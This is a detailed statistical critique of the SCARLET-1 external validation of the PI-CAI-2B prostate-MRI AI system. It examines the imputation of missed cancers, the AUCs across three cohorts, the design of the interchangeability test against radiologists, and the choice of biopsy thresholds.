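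Saha and colleagues start by assigning each man with a negative scan and no biopsy a 3 percent chance of having significant cancer. They based this figure on the PI-CAI study, a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 7,321 patients, and a later round of screening in Stockholm. Wallström and colleagues report that of the 1,500 men eligible for rescreening in Stockholm after two to three years, 617 had an MRI, 84 had a suspicious area and 48 (3.2 percent) had significant cancer.

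The Stockholm figure of 3.2 percent is only a rough guide to what the first scan missed. Some of the 48 cancers will have grown since the first round, which makes the figure too high. But most of the 1,500 men had no second scan, and most of those with a clean second scan had no biopsy, so other cancers may have stayed hidden. The 1,500 also seem to include men without an earlier clean scan.

Using the same starting figure for all three groups is also odd, because a negative scan is less reassuring in a man who was already likely to have cancer. With readers as good as the 62 radiologists in the PI-CAI study, the chance of significant cancer after a negative scan would be about 7 percent in PRIME, 4 percent in Stockholm and 1 percent in London. With readers as good as the original hospital radiologists in that study, it would be about 2, 1 and 0.2 percent. Either way, a PRIME patient with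 a negative scan has about ten times the risk of a man in the London group with the same result. Three percent is a sensible middle value, but it is unlikely to be right for both PRIME and London.

The second step closes part of this gap. The team fitted a logistic regression to the 1,000 test cases of the PI-CAI study, in which every man's outcome was known, and used it to adjust the 3 percent for each man's age and PSA level. This would put a 72-year-old with a PSA of 9 above 3 percent and a 52-year-old with a PSA of 1 below it. The formula is based on men whom doctors had referred to specialist hospitals in the Netherlands and Norway, so it may fit the screened men less well.

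Next, a computer draws an outcome for every unverified man according to his own probability. A man with a 3 percent chance gets "cancer" in about three of every hundred draws. The team planned 100 draws per man, which gives 100 complete versions of each group. Men who had biopsies keep their real results in every version.

The protocol's counts show what this means for Stockholm. There were 765 unverified men, and

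765 × 0.03 ≈ 23.

Before the adjustment for age and PSA, each version of the Stockholm group contains about 23 assumed cancers and roughly 194 real ones. The number of assumed cancers varies by chance, mostly between 14 and 32, and different men are assumed to have cancer in each version. Nobody knows which additional men, if any, really had a tumour, but the method only requires the total and spread to be reasonable.

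Finally, the researchers calculate the AUC in each of the 100 versions and take the average as the result. The confidence interval has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. One is the ordinary kind: another sample of men would have given a slightly different AUC. The other comes from the invented outcomes, and the disagreement among the 100 versions measures it. The total variance is

T = U + B × (1 + 1/m),

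where U is the average variance of the AUC within a single version, B is the variance between the versions and m is the number of versions, here 100. Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.015, and the 100 AUCs scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then T is 0.015² + 0.01² × 1.01, or about 0.00033. The square root of this is 0.018, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends 0.036 to each side of the average. If the team had filled the gaps once and treated the guesses as facts, the interval would have extended only 0.030 to each side, which would have been too confident.

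The assumed cancers matter much more in some groups than in others:

| | PRIME | STHLM3-MRI | IP1-PROSTAGRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers at the assumed prevalence | 143 | 194 | 16 |
| Unverified men | 156 | 765 | 229 |
| Assumed cancers at 3 percent | 5 | 23 | 7 |
| Assumed cancers as a share of all | 3% | 11% | 30% |

### The three AUCs

The system reached an AUC of 0.86 in PRIME, 0.89 in STHLM3-MRI and 0.84 in IP1-PROSTAGRAM.

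Neither Hall nor Yesil gives confidence intervals for these figures. A standard approximation gives rough intervals from only the AUC and the numbers of men with and without cancer. It leaves out the uncertainty from imputation, so the real intervals are probably a little wider.

| | AUC | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 0.86 | 0.82–0.90 |
| STHLM3-MRI | 0.89 | 0.86–0.92 |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 0.84 | 0.72–0.96 |

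The London result is so imprecise because only about 16 men in that group had significant cancer. An AUC compares men with cancer to men without it, and having 374 men without cancer doesn't make up for having so few with it. Huang and colleagues, who plan to use the same group, also note that its few positive cases limit precision. The SCARLET-1 protocol includes a calculation to show that each group is large enough, but that calculation is for the share of men for whom the system agrees with the diagnosis. All 391 men count toward that share, so its expected margin of error was under 5 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the AUC.

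Hall's article on the study opens with the highest of the three figures, 0.89, and gives the other two further down. The 0.89 applies to men who have a scan because of a blood test, which is how most screening trials now work. PRIME's 0.86 is more relevant to a man whose doctor suspects cancer, because he would belong to that group. For a country considering MRI as a first screening test, the relevant figure is 0.84, though it is uncertain.

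### Why Stockholm came out highest

Chance alone could explain the order. The gap between PRIME and Stockholm is 0.03, and with groups of this size, gaps that large occur quite often between equally difficult sets of scans. London's interval easily covers both other results.

If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the men without cancer differed between the two groups. In PRIME, according to the protocol's figures, more than half of the men without significant cancer had a biopsy, usually because something on the scan looked suspicious. In Stockholm only about a fifth did. Expert radiologists had already judged the scans of the other four fifths to be clear, so it should be easy for a program to rank these men below a man with a visible tumour. A high AUC in Stockholm may therefore be due in good part to the large number of easy comparisons.

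The cancers in Stockholm were not especially easy to detect. Abbadi and colleagues looked at 169 men from the first round of the trial who had a PSA of at least 3 and a PI-RADS score of exactly 3, which means the radiologists found their scans ambiguous. Of these men, 62 had significant cancer, roughly a third of the significant cancers in the whole Stockholm group.

The London result is harder to explain, because the AUC was lowest there even though the men were the healthiest. The tumours may have been smaller. When every man has an MRI regardless of his PSA, the scans find some cancers before they have raised the PSA level much. In RE-IMAGINE, a similar British study, 15 of the 25 men with significant cancer had a PSA below 3, according to Wallström and colleagues. Stockholm's blood tests would have filtered out some men like these. But with only 16 cancers in the London group, three or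 four difficult cases are enough to lower the AUC noticeably, so the low figure is weak evidence of a real difference.

The scanners probably also played some part. All the Stockholm scans came from two types of scanner in one city, while PRIME's came from 14 types in 18 cities. But the London trial also used only two types, both from one manufacturer, and its AUC was no higher. Image quality seems to have mattered more than the number of scanner types.

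Evidence from another prostate AI indicates that the AUC can change with the kind of patient, even when the software stays the same. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) reports that this AI had an AUC of 0.813 across 600 patients, but a significantly lower one among men on active surveillance, who have a known cancer and get regular checks instead of treatment. The AUCs from SCARLET-1's three outside groups do not apply to such men, because Saha's team excluded anyone with an earlier finding of prostate cancer, even of grade group 1.

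### How far the 0.89 depends on the assumed cancers

The protocol specifies the corrected AUC for all three groups, so the published 0.89 is presumably an average over 100 versions of the Stockholm data. A rough calculation shows how much the 23 assumed cancers contribute.

The computer chooses the assumed cancers by age and PSA and ignores the scan. A chosen man will therefore usually have the same sort of score as the other men with clean scans, and in a comparison with a man without cancer, he will come out ahead only about half the time. (Slightly less than half, in fact, because the biopsied men without cancer tend to have higher scores.) To reach an overall AUC of 0.89 despite 23 cancers at coin-toss level, the system must have ordered the pairs involving the 194 confirmed cancers correctly about 94 percent of the time:

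(194 × 0.94 + 23 × 0.50) / 217 ≈ 0.89.

With the same scores but a different assumption about the missing biopsies, the AUC would have been different:

| Assumed chance of cancer after a negative scan | Assumed cancers in Stockholm | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 8 | 0.92 |
| 3% | 23 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 38 | 0.86 |

So moving the assumption by two percentage points changes the AUC by about as much as the gap between Stockholm and PRIME. In PRIME, the correction lowers the AUC by only about 0.01, because it adds five assumed cancers to 143 real ones.

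The correction may well underestimate the system's accuracy. Radiologists miss some tumours because they don't show on MRI at all, and no program that looks at the same images will find those. They also overlook some tumours that are visible. If PI-CAI-2B gives men with these visible tumours high scores, the corrected AUC won't reflect that, because the imputation assigns the assumed cancers without regard to the images. If 3 percent is about right, the true AUC in Stockholm is therefore more likely to be above 0.89 than below it, with 0.94 as a rough upper limit. If the published figure turned out to be the uncorrected one, the same 23 men would lower it to about 0.85.

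The London figures fit this calculation less well. If the system ranked the seven assumed cancers no better than chance, it could have reached 0.84 only by ranking the 16 confirmed cancers almost perfectly, at about 0.99, which is hard to believe. The adjustment for PSA probably explains the mismatch. Most of these men will have had a low PSA, which would push their chances of cancer well below 3 percent and leave perhaps two or three assumed cancers instead of seven. The same adjustment may also have lowered the Stockholm total, but by less, because those men were scanned after raised blood tests.

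PSA may also count twice. Huang and colleagues run PI-CAI-2B on images alone, but they report that the released version can combine its image score with clinical information. If the SCARLET-1 scores included PSA, a man with a high PSA would be more likely both to get a high score and to be assumed to have cancer. The scores and assumed cancers would then agree partly because both depend on PSA, which would raise the AUC a little.

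### Results by age and ethnicity

In the protocol, the team planned to calculate separate AUCs for four age groups (under 50, 50 to 59, 60 to 69, and 70 or over) and four ethnic categories based on a US government classification (White; Asian; Black, African or Caribbean; and mixed or multiple). According to Yesil's summary of the published paper, age, ethnicity, the cancer's location and the patient's baseline risk shifted the mean AUC by only 0.02. The protocol does not list location or baseline risk as subgroups, so the team seems to have added those two later.

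A shift of 0.02 is encouragingly small, and much smaller than the effect of image quality. But an average can hide a problem in one group. If the AUC stayed the same in three ethnic groups and fell by 0.08 in the fourth, the average change would be 0.02. Yesil does not list the AUC for each group, and Hall notes that the researchers named the small subgroups as a limitation.

Only 866 of the 1,974 men can be included in the analysis by ethnicity, because the Stockholm trial did not record ethnicity for its 1,108 men. PRIME and IP1-PROSTAGRAM recorded it for everyone, and about 159 of their men had significant cancer. An ethnic group that made up a tenth of these 866 men would have around 16 cancers, the same number as the whole London group, so its AUC would have a similar margin of error of about 0.12 in each direction. The study could not reliably tell an AUC of 0.86 from one of 0.76 in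 a group of that size.

SCARLET-1's imputation of missed cancers uses only age and PSA, although Huang and colleagues list ethnicity among the established predictors that doctors routinely use to judge a man's risk. If men of one ethnic group have more missed cancers than expected from their age and PSA, the imputation assigns them too few, and the system looks better in that group than it is.

Age has fewer gaps because every trial recorded it. However, the Stockholm trial invited men aged 50 to 74 and the London trial men aged 50 to 69, so any results for men under 50 or over 74 come almost entirely from PRIME. The correction also assigns more assumed cancers to older men by design. These lower the AUC, so the system could appear slightly worse in men over 70 even if it read their scans as well as those of younger men.

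## Comparing the system with radiologists

SCARLET-1's main result is the share of men for whom PI-CAI-2B's yes or no matched their standard-of-care diagnosis, not the AUC. Yesil reports a match for 395 of 476 men in PRIME (83.0 percent), 974 of 1,108 in Stockholm (87.9 percent) and 342 of 390 in London (87.7 percent).

Hall compares two of these rates with lower ones for "unassisted radiologist" evaluation, 67.4 percent in PRIME and 72.8 percent in London, and describes the system's agreement as about 15 percent higher (the gaps are 15.6 and 14.9 percentage points). According to the protocol, the radiologists' figures are estimates from an earlier study, and nobody rereads the scans. Most people would take Hall's comparison to mean that radiologists without AI help had read the same scans and done worse.

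### How the team arrived at 67.4 percent

Saha and colleagues used data from the PI-CAI study, in which 62 radiologists read 400 Dutch and Norwegian scans. For each scan, Saha and colleagues calculated the share of radiologists whose verdict matched the diagnosis. They then averaged those shares separately for the 133 men with significant cancer and the 267 without it.

| Cutoff | Agreement, men with significant cancer | Agreement, men without it |
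|---|---|---|
| PI-RADS 3 | 89.5% | 58.1% |
| PI-RADS 4 | 84.6% | 72.4% |

These measures are equivalent to sensitivity and specificity. At PI-RADS 3, they differ by less than half a percentage point from the 89.4% sensitivity and 57.7% specificity that the PI-CAI study reported.

The outside groups contain different shares of men with cancer, so the team weighted the two averages accordingly. For PRIME it assumed that 30 percent of the men had significant cancer and used the cutoff of PI-RADS 3:

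0.30 × 89.5 + 0.70 × 58.1 = 67.5 percent.

For the two screening groups it used PI-RADS 4, the cutoff that a recent review recommends for screening. The protocol gives 74.6 percent for Stockholm and 73.0 percent for London. (The formula actually yields 74.5 and 72.9, a difference too small to matter.)

Hall's figures of 67.4 and 72.8 percent are almost the same as the planned ones. If 29.6 percent of the men in PRIME and 3.3 percent of those in London turned out to have significant cancer, the formula would give exactly the published numbers. So the figures for "unassisted radiologists" are almost certainly the protocol's estimate, updated with the actual share of men who had significant cancer.

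### Other scans and other radiologists

The weighting corrects for how many men have cancer. It does nothing about how difficult their scans are, and that matters a lot in screening. The PI-CAI men were patients whom doctors had referred to specialist centres. At a cutoff of PI-RADS 4, the average radiologist wrongly flagged more than a quarter of those who had no significant cancer. In PROBASE, the German screening trial of 45-year-olds, the same cutoff gave a specificity of 88 percent. Putting that number into the London estimate in place of 72.4 gives

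0.04 × 84.6 + 0.96 × 88 = 87.9 percent,

which is practically the system's own result. Men of 45 are an imperfect stand-in for Londoners aged 50 to 69, but changing a single input to another plausible value removes the whole gap.

The radiologists' disagreements also suggest that the choice of scans matters. At PI-RADS 3, the average reader correctly classified 58.1 percent of the men without significant cancer. If the readers had made their mistakes independently, two readers would have agreed on such a man about 51 percent of the time (0.581² + 0.419²), but they agreed 65.8 percent of the time. Evidently most radiologists misread some scans and hardly any misread others, so a set with fewer of the difficult scans would raise every reader's score.

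The result depends on which radiologists one picks, too. With the figures that The ASCO Post reports for the hospitals' own radiologists, who did not have to read alone as the 62 did, the PRIME estimate would have been

0.30 × 96.1 + 0.70 × 69.0 = 77.1 percent,

almost ten points higher. Those radiologists had helped to determine who got a biopsy, so 77.1 is probably too generous. But 67.5 is low for a hospital where radiologists discuss difficult cases.

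### The interchangeability test

The team's formal criterion is interchangeability, meaning that a hospital could replace a randomly chosen radiologist with the system and get the standard-of-care diagnosis about as often. The method draws on Nancy Obuchowski's work on comparing imaging methods when no certain diagnosis is available. Obuchowski, a statistician at the Cleveland Clinic, co-wrote the protocol.

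In each of the three groups, Saha and colleagues turn the system's scores into verdicts and calculate the share that matches the diagnosis. They compute a 95 percent confidence interval for that share by resampling the group's members a million times. The system passes if the lower end of the interval is above the radiologists' estimated agreement minus 5 percentage points. Because running three tests raises the chance of a lucky pass, the team also applies a standard correction for multiple testing.

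For PRIME, the threshold is therefore 67.5 − 5 = 62.5 percent. PI-CAI-2B agreed with the diagnosis in 83.0 percent of cases, with a margin of error of 3.4 points either way by the usual approximation. The lower limit is 79.6 percent, which is 17 points above the threshold. To pass, the system needed to agree with the diagnosis for about 318 of the 476 men, and it did so for 395.

| | PRIME | STHLM3-MRI | IP1-PROSTAGRAM |
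|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' agreement (protocol estimate) | 67.5% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| Bar for the lower limit | 62.5% | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| System's agreement | 83.0% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| Lower limit (approximate) | 79.6% | 86.0% | 84.4% |

Yesil confirms that the results met the criterion. The team had publicly committed to the criterion well before publication. Ridley's *Can AI MRI support population-based screening for prostate cancer?*, a preview of a December 2025 conference talk, gives the same hypothesis as the protocol.

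A more conventional study would have tested whether the system was at least as accurate as the radiologists who had read the scans in the three trials. Saha and colleagues give two reasons for not making that their main comparison. First, an ordinary test of accuracy needs a reliable diagnosis for every man, so they would have had to exclude most men with a negative scan because they had not had a biopsy, whereas a test of agreement can include everybody. Second, the readings in the trials came from particular experts who reached a consensus, and a hospital considering the system would rather know how it compares with an average radiologist.

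The second reason is a good one, because a clinic with no prostate specialist can't call on two experts in Stockholm instead of using PI-CAI-2B. The first is weaker than it looks, because the agreement rate is calculated in the same way as ordinary accuracy, with every unbiopsied man counted as healthy. "Agreement" is a more honest name for it, but we still don't know whether the unbiopsied men had cancer.

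The team also warns in the protocol against interpreting the main comparison as a test of whether the system is non-inferior to the original readings. This misinterpretation later appeared in the news.

### Different thresholds for the system and the radiologists

To turn PI-CAI-2B's scores into verdicts, the team planned to use the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

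A perfect test has an index of 1, and a test that flags people at random has an index of 0. In the earlier example of ten men, the threshold of 40 had a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 71 percent, so J = 0.71. The threshold of 70 gives 0.67 and the threshold of 20 gives 0.43, so 40 is the best-balanced of the three by this measure.

The radiologists had no such choice. Their PRIME estimate uses PI-RADS 3, a deliberately cautious cutoff that accepts many false alarms in order to miss few cancers. Most men in any of these groups have no significant cancer, so false alarms are the quickest way to lose agreement. Saha and colleagues showed how large the effect is in the simulation described earlier:

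| AUC of the simulated system | Agreement at the radiologists' specificity | Agreement at the best-balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 63.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.80 | 64.9% | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 0.90 | 68.5% | 82.5% |
| 0.95 | 69.5% | 88.2% |
| 0.99 | 69.9% | 95.1% |

The 62 radiologists had an AUC of 0.86 in the PI-CAI study, and their estimated agreement in PRIME was 67.5 percent. The simulation gives almost the same agreement for a system with an AUC of 0.85 at the radiologists' specificity. Moving that system to its best-balanced threshold raises its agreement to 77.2 percent without making it any better at recognising cancer. A program as good as the average radiologist would therefore appear to lead by about ten points, which is most of the 15.6-point lead that Hall reports for PRIME.

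Moving the radiologists' cutoff has a similar effect. At PI-RADS 4, their estimated agreement in PRIME would be

0.30 × 84.6 + 0.70 × 72.4 = 76.1 percent,

and the system's lead would shrink to about seven points. At PI-RADS 3 in London, on the other hand, their estimate would drop to 59.4 percent, and the lead would nearly double to 28 points. The gap depends so much on the cutoff that it says little about skill.

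The mismatch also makes the interchangeability test easy to pass. A simulated system with an AUC of 0.75, clearly worse than the average radiologist, matches the diagnosis 70.0 percent of the time at its best-balanced threshold. In a group the size of PRIME, the lower limit would be about 65.9 percent, above the 62.5 percent needed to pass.

Saha and colleagues chose Youden's index because matching the radiologists' specificity would have capped agreement at about 70 percent. Matching their sensitivity, which the missing biopsies inflate, would have required the system to flag nearly everyone. They say the threshold is only for this calculation and advise against using it in clinics. But they could have given the radiologists an equally favourable cutoff in PRIME, and their data would have allowed it.

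PI-CAI-2B reached 83.0 percent agreement in PRIME, compared with the roughly 78 percent that the simulation suggests for its AUC of 0.86. Part of the difference may come from the correction for missed cancers, which lowers the AUC but does not affect the agreement rate. The threshold may also have helped. The protocol does not specify which scans the team would use to find the best-balanced threshold, and if they used the test group itself, the threshold will fit that group a little too well. That would matter most in London, where there were so few cancers.

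At the best-balanced threshold, where agreement in the screening groups was high, the system probably missed about one in four of the known significant cancers. The average radiologist in the PI-CAI study, at a cutoff of PI-RADS 4, missed about one in seven. The estimate for the system comes from a threshold Hall mentions, at which sensitivity was 73 to 76 percent and specificity was 88 to 90 percent. Weighted by the assumed shares of men with cancer, those figures give agreement of about 87.6 percent in Stockholm and 87.4 percent in London. Both are within half a percentage point of the published rates, so Hall's threshold is probably the best-balanced one.

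### A rule that calls every scan negative

Under the protocol's assumptions about how many men had significant cancer, reporting "no cancer" for every man would pass the test in all three groups. It would agree with the diagnosis in about 70 percent of PRIME cases, 83 percent in Stockholm and 96 percent in London. The lower limits would be roughly 66, 81 and 94 percent, above the required 62.5, 69.6 and 68.0 percent. In London, it would match the diagnosis in about 375 cases, compared with 342 for PI-CAI-2B.

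PI-CAI-2B still detects cancer better than a rule that calls every man negative. It found about three quarters of the known significant cancers in the screening groups, and the rule would have found none. The system's AUC was 0.84 to 0.89, while the rule's is 0.5 because it gives every man the same answer and so cannot rank them. The rule also has a Youden's index of 0, and the team chose the system's threshold to make that index as high as possible.

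The objection does show that passing the test is weak evidence, because a useless method can also pass it. The main evidence that PI-CAI-2B recognises cancer is the AUCs, which the team listed among its secondary measures.

Two raters will agree on some cases by chance, and statisticians have measures of agreement that correct for this. Saha and colleagues report one of them, Krippendorff's alpha, for their simulated systems. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The simulated system with an AUC of 0.85 had an alpha of 0.49 at its best-balanced threshold and 0.33 at the radiologists' specificity. Neither Hall nor Yesil gives an alpha for PI-CAI-2B, but the sensitivity and specificity in Hall's report allow a rough calculation. It comes to about 0.6 in Stockholm and about 0.25 in London, although the raw agreement rates were nearly the same, at 87.9 and 87.7 percent. London's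 alpha is lower because nearly all the men there were healthy, so more of the agreement would be expected by chance.

### Radiologists as the answer key

For the men without a biopsy, "agreement with the standard of care" means agreement with radiologists, so any tumour that the system detected and the radiologists missed counts as an error by the system.

Hidden cancers would have little effect on the result of the interchangeability test. The team assumes that there were roughly 23 in Stockholm. If the system flagged all of them, its true agreement would be 90.0 percent instead of 87.9, and if it missed all of them, 85.8 percent. Both are far above the threshold of 69.6 percent. In PRIME, with about five hidden cancers, the rate would change by one point.

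The problem is more serious when the AI is compared with radiologists whose readings also help determine the correct answers. For example, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* compared a different product, Pi, with the original readings of 252 men's scans at six British sites, where the radiologists had worked with a multidisciplinary team. Pi had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.95. The researchers assumed that men with a negative scan and no biopsy were healthy, so the radiologists were counted as right about all of these men. An unknown part of their lead must come from that assumption. Pi still counted as non-inferior, though the study allowed a generous margin of 10 percent.

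Saha's estimate for the average radiologist has the opposite problem. Because the PI-CAI researchers had followed up their patients, a cancer that a radiologist missed had a fair chance of being found later and counted as a miss. In the outside groups, a cancer that PI-CAI-2B missed was less likely to be recorded. If the average radiologist had also been credited with finding every cancer, the PRIME estimate would rise from 67.5 to 70.7 percent, so the fuller record of missed cancers explains at most about three points of the gap.

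A prospective trial can avoid much of this. The European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* describes one such trial, PARADIGM, in which men will have a targeted biopsy of any suspicious lesion that either the AI or the radiologist identifies. Tumours that both miss may remain unknown, but they would count against both equally.

### The original readings

The numbers of scans and biopsies allow a rough estimate of how accurate the trials' own radiologists were. In London, the simplest case, the radiologists flagged 43 scans at PI-RADS 4, and 32 of those were false alarms. If 16 men had significant cancer in all, the radiologists also missed five. They would then have made 37 errors among 408 men, agreeing with the diagnosis in about 91 percent of cases. The estimate for an "unassisted radiologist" was 73 percent, and the system reached 87.7 percent.

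Of the 1,143 men in the Stockholm protocol, 765 had no biopsy and count as correctly cleared. About 194 of the other 378 had significant cancer. If all 378 had a score of 3 or more, the radiologists agreed with the diagnosis for 959 men, or 84 percent, at a cutoff of PI-RADS 3. A cutoff of 4 would also have cleared the men who scored exactly 3. Abbadi and colleagues counted 169 such men, and clearing them would have added 62 misses and removed 107 false alarms, raising agreement to 1,004 men, or 88 percent. PI-CAI-2B's rate was 87.9 percent.

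In PRIME, by contrast, the same method gives the radiologists only about 63 percent at PI-RADS 3, or somewhat more if some of the men had a biopsy despite a clear scan. The system is 20 points ahead, but this again compares its best-balanced threshold with a cautious one for the radiologists. The radiologists' figure at a cutoff of 4 can't be calculated without a count of the men who scored exactly 3.

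These are rough estimates, and they favour the radiologists, whose readings helped to decide who had a biopsy. Even so, 91 and 88 percent are hard to reconcile with the system's 15-point lead in screening.

The published paper also directly compares the system with radiologists in the two screening groups. In Stockholm, according to Hall, PI-CAI-2B found about 26 percent more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. Any reader who lowers the threshold for flagging a scan will find more cancers and raise more false alarms, so this result doesn't show whether the system or the radiologists read scans better. In London, the system found a similar number of significant cancers with over 19 percent fewer unnecessary biopsies, which would be an improvement.

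However, Hall links these results to patients whose disease had been verified by biopsy. If the count of unnecessary biopsies covers only men who had a biopsy, it leaves out healthy men whom the system flagged but the radiologists had sent home. Those men would also have needed a biopsy if doctors had followed the system. A specificity of 88 percent in London means about 45 false positives, compared with the radiologists' 32 at PI-RADS 4. The reduction in unnecessary biopsies may therefore disappear when all the men are counted, and the numbers are small.

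Another AI system did worse in a similar comparison. *AI Prostate MRI Misses Specificity* summarises a 2025 study by Langkilde and colleagues, who tested a deep-learning tool on scans from a screening trial. Its AUC was about 0.83, close to PI-CAI-2B's 0.84 in London. When the researchers set the tool to the same sensitivity as the radiologists, its specificity was lower than theirs, so using it would have led to more healthy men having biopsies. An AUC in the low 0.80s evidently does not guarantee that a system will match radiologists in a screening programme.

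### Comparable, but not 15 percent better

Saha's team fairly describes the system as "comparable" to radiologists. PI-CAI-2B's AUC of 0.86 in PRIME is the same as that of the 62 radiologists in the PI-CAI study, although on different scans. In the screening groups, its agreement with the diagnosis is within a few points of what the trials' own radiologists seem to have achieved. The earlier system, PI-CAI-1, also matched the original readers of its test scans. PI-CAI-2B could still be modestly better or worse than radiologists, especially in London. In the Dutch report *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat*, van den Elsen (2026) writes that the system did as well as an average radiologist, which is about right.

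The 15-point gap comes from comparing the program at its most favorable threshold with radiologists at a fixed one. The radiologists read different men's scans, and the team then adjusted their results by formula. In PRIME, the choice of threshold alone could account for about ten of the points. In London, using a more realistic specificity for screening would account for all of them. These percentages cannot show that the system is better than an average radiologist working alone, though it may well be somewhat better, as PI-CAI-1 was in the 2024 study.

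To show this, researchers would need to have radiologists read the same scans as the system and compare the two at the same sensitivity. Some of this work may already exist for London. In *Diagnostic accuracy of a ‘stage-gated’ approach for reporting prostate screening MRI*, Thorley, Parry and colleagues had three radiologists independently review the IP1-PROSTAGRAM scans. Because the study was testing a new two-step way of reporting, the readings do not quite reflect ordinary practice, but they are of the relevant men.

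## Setting the threshold for biopsy

An AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a hospital needs a single threshold to decide which men should have a biopsy. When the SCARLET-1 paper compared PI-CAI-2B directly with the trials' own radiologists, the AI used a fairly strict threshold, which gave it a sensitivity of 73 to 76 percent and a specificity of 88 to 90 percent in the two screening groups.

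The AI's error rates were therefore nearly the same in Stockholm and London, yet the comparisons gave opposite results. In Stockholm, the AI detected 26 percent more high-grade cancers, but with more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies. In London, detection was similar, with 19 percent fewer unnecessary biopsies.

### Why Stockholm and London differed

Hall gives these percentages without counts and does not define "high-grade". The term probably means grade group 2 or higher, since Saha and colleagues planned no separate analysis of the higher grades. The comparison apparently covers only men who had a biopsy.

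Thorley and colleagues, who reanalysed 385 of the trial's scans, provide the radiologists' results for London. At a cutoff of PI-RADS 4, the original readings would have led to biopsies for 42 men. Of the 37 with biopsy results, 11 had significant cancer and 26 did not. A fall from 26 unnecessary biopsies to 21 is a reduction of 19.2 percent, so the published reduction may well amount to five men.

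Even those five are doubtful, because the system's specificity implies 37 to 45 false positives in the whole London group. If the count includes only 21 of them, a clinic that followed the system would have done another 16 to 24 needless biopsies, a net increase rather than a saving.

If the system found about 75 percent of the known cancers in Stockholm, and that was 26 percent more than the radiologists found, the radiologists found only about 60 percent. At a threshold of PI-RADS 3 they would get credit for nearly every cancer on record, so the comparison must have used PI-RADS 4, which counts every cancer with a score of exactly 3 as a miss. But the radiologists had marked those tumours as suspicious, and the men had biopsies.

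With the protocol's figures for the group (1,143 men, about 194 of them with significant cancer), the three options compare roughly as follows:

| Stockholm, rough estimates | Significant cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, cutoff PI-RADS 3 | 194 | 184 |
| PI-CAI-2B | 145 | up to 104 |
| Radiologists, cutoff PI-RADS 4 | 115 | up to 52 |

The system's results lie between those of the radiologists' two cutoffs. A hospital could get about the same results without software by biopsying every man with a score of 4 or 5 and a random 40% of the men with a score of 3. That would find about 147 cancers and cause about 105 unnecessary biopsies. This estimate is somewhat biased in the radiologists' favor, but it gives no reason to think that the system got more information from the Stockholm scans than they did.

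The two groups probably differed because the radiologists used high scores differently. Among men without significant cancer, the London radiologists gave a 4 or 5 to about 8 percent, and the Stockholm radiologists to at most 5 or 6 percent. When radiologists give high scores this sparingly, a program has plenty of room to find more cancers but hardly any to save biopsies. The London radiologists also scored the scans without knowing the men's PSA levels, which may have made them less sure which men to clear.

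The rules for biopsy also differed. In London, a raised PSA or a suspicious ultrasound was enough to justify a biopsy, so many of the men who had a needless one had clean MRI scans, which a program can easily classify as negative. In Stockholm, nearly all the needless biopsies followed a scan that a radiologist had wrongly judged suspicious, and a program is likely to make the same mistake.

### A thousand scans

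Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 men and uses a threshold with 75 percent sensitivity and 89 percent specificity, in the middle of the reported ranges. If 17 percent of the men have significant cancer, as the protocol assumed for Stockholm, the system finds about 128 of the 170 men who have it and wrongly flags about 91 of the 830 who do not.

| | 17% prevalence | 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 128 | 30 |
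| Cancers missed | 42 | 10 |
| Men flagged wrongly | 91 | 106 |
| Share of flagged men with cancer | 58% | 22% |
| Share of cleared men with cancer | 5.4% | 1.2% |

At the lower prevalence, the system flags 136 men for biopsy to find 30 cancers. *Requirements for AI development and reporting for MRI prostate cancer detection* (2025), from the PI-RADS steering committee, gives a range of 40 to 70 percent for the share of lesions scored 4 or higher that are cancer. The first column falls inside that range and the second well below it. But radiologists also fall below it in screening. In the London trial, 30 percent of the men who had a biopsy after a score of 4 or 5 had significant cancer.

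A negative result is more reassuring at the lower prevalence, where a man whom the system clears has about a 1 in 86 chance of significant cancer, compared with 1 in 18 at the higher prevalence.

These figures assume that the measured rates also hold for men who had no biopsy, which may not be true. The 75 percent is a share of known cancers. The researchers' correction for missing biopsies implies that roughly 23 more men in the Stockholm group had hidden tumours. If the system flagged those men only as often as it flagged healthy men, it would have found 148 of 217 cancers, or 68 percent. If it instead detected tumours that the radiologists missed, both its sensitivity and its specificity would be higher than measured.

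### What another cancer costs

A lower threshold would catch some of the missed cancers. Saha and colleagues planned to report a second threshold, set to reach 90 percent sensitivity, and their simulation indicates what it might cost. The simulated system with an AUC of 0.85 had a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 78 percent at its best-balanced threshold. At a looser threshold, it had 90 percent sensitivity and 57 percent specificity. For every 1,000 men scanned, the looser threshold has these effects:

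| Prevalence | Extra cancers found | Extra unnecessary biopsies | Extra biopsies per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (PRIME) | 45 | 147 | 3 |
| 17% (Stockholm) | 26 | 174 | 7 |
| 4% (London) | 6 | 202 | 34 |

Readers can use the last column to choose a threshold based on how bad they consider a missed cancer compared with an unnecessary biopsy. Someone who considers a missed cancer as bad as 20 unnecessary biopsies should choose the looser threshold in the first two groups and the stricter one in the third. Someone who considers it as bad as 50 should choose the looser threshold in every group.

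The threshold that maximises Youden's index doesn't help with this question, because it treats one missed cancer as equivalent to (1 − p)/p unnecessary biopsies, where p is the prevalence. That is about two biopsies for the men with suspected cancer in PRIME and 24 for the healthy volunteers in London. Few doctors would want to accept more unnecessary biopsies per cancer in healthy volunteers than in men with suspected cancer.

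In diagnosis, the case for a low threshold is strong. The men already have a raised PSA or some other warning sign, about three in ten have significant cancer, and a false negative may end the investigation. Finding each extra significant cancer takes only a few more biopsies. The main argument against a low threshold is that more biopsies also find more grade group 1 cancers.

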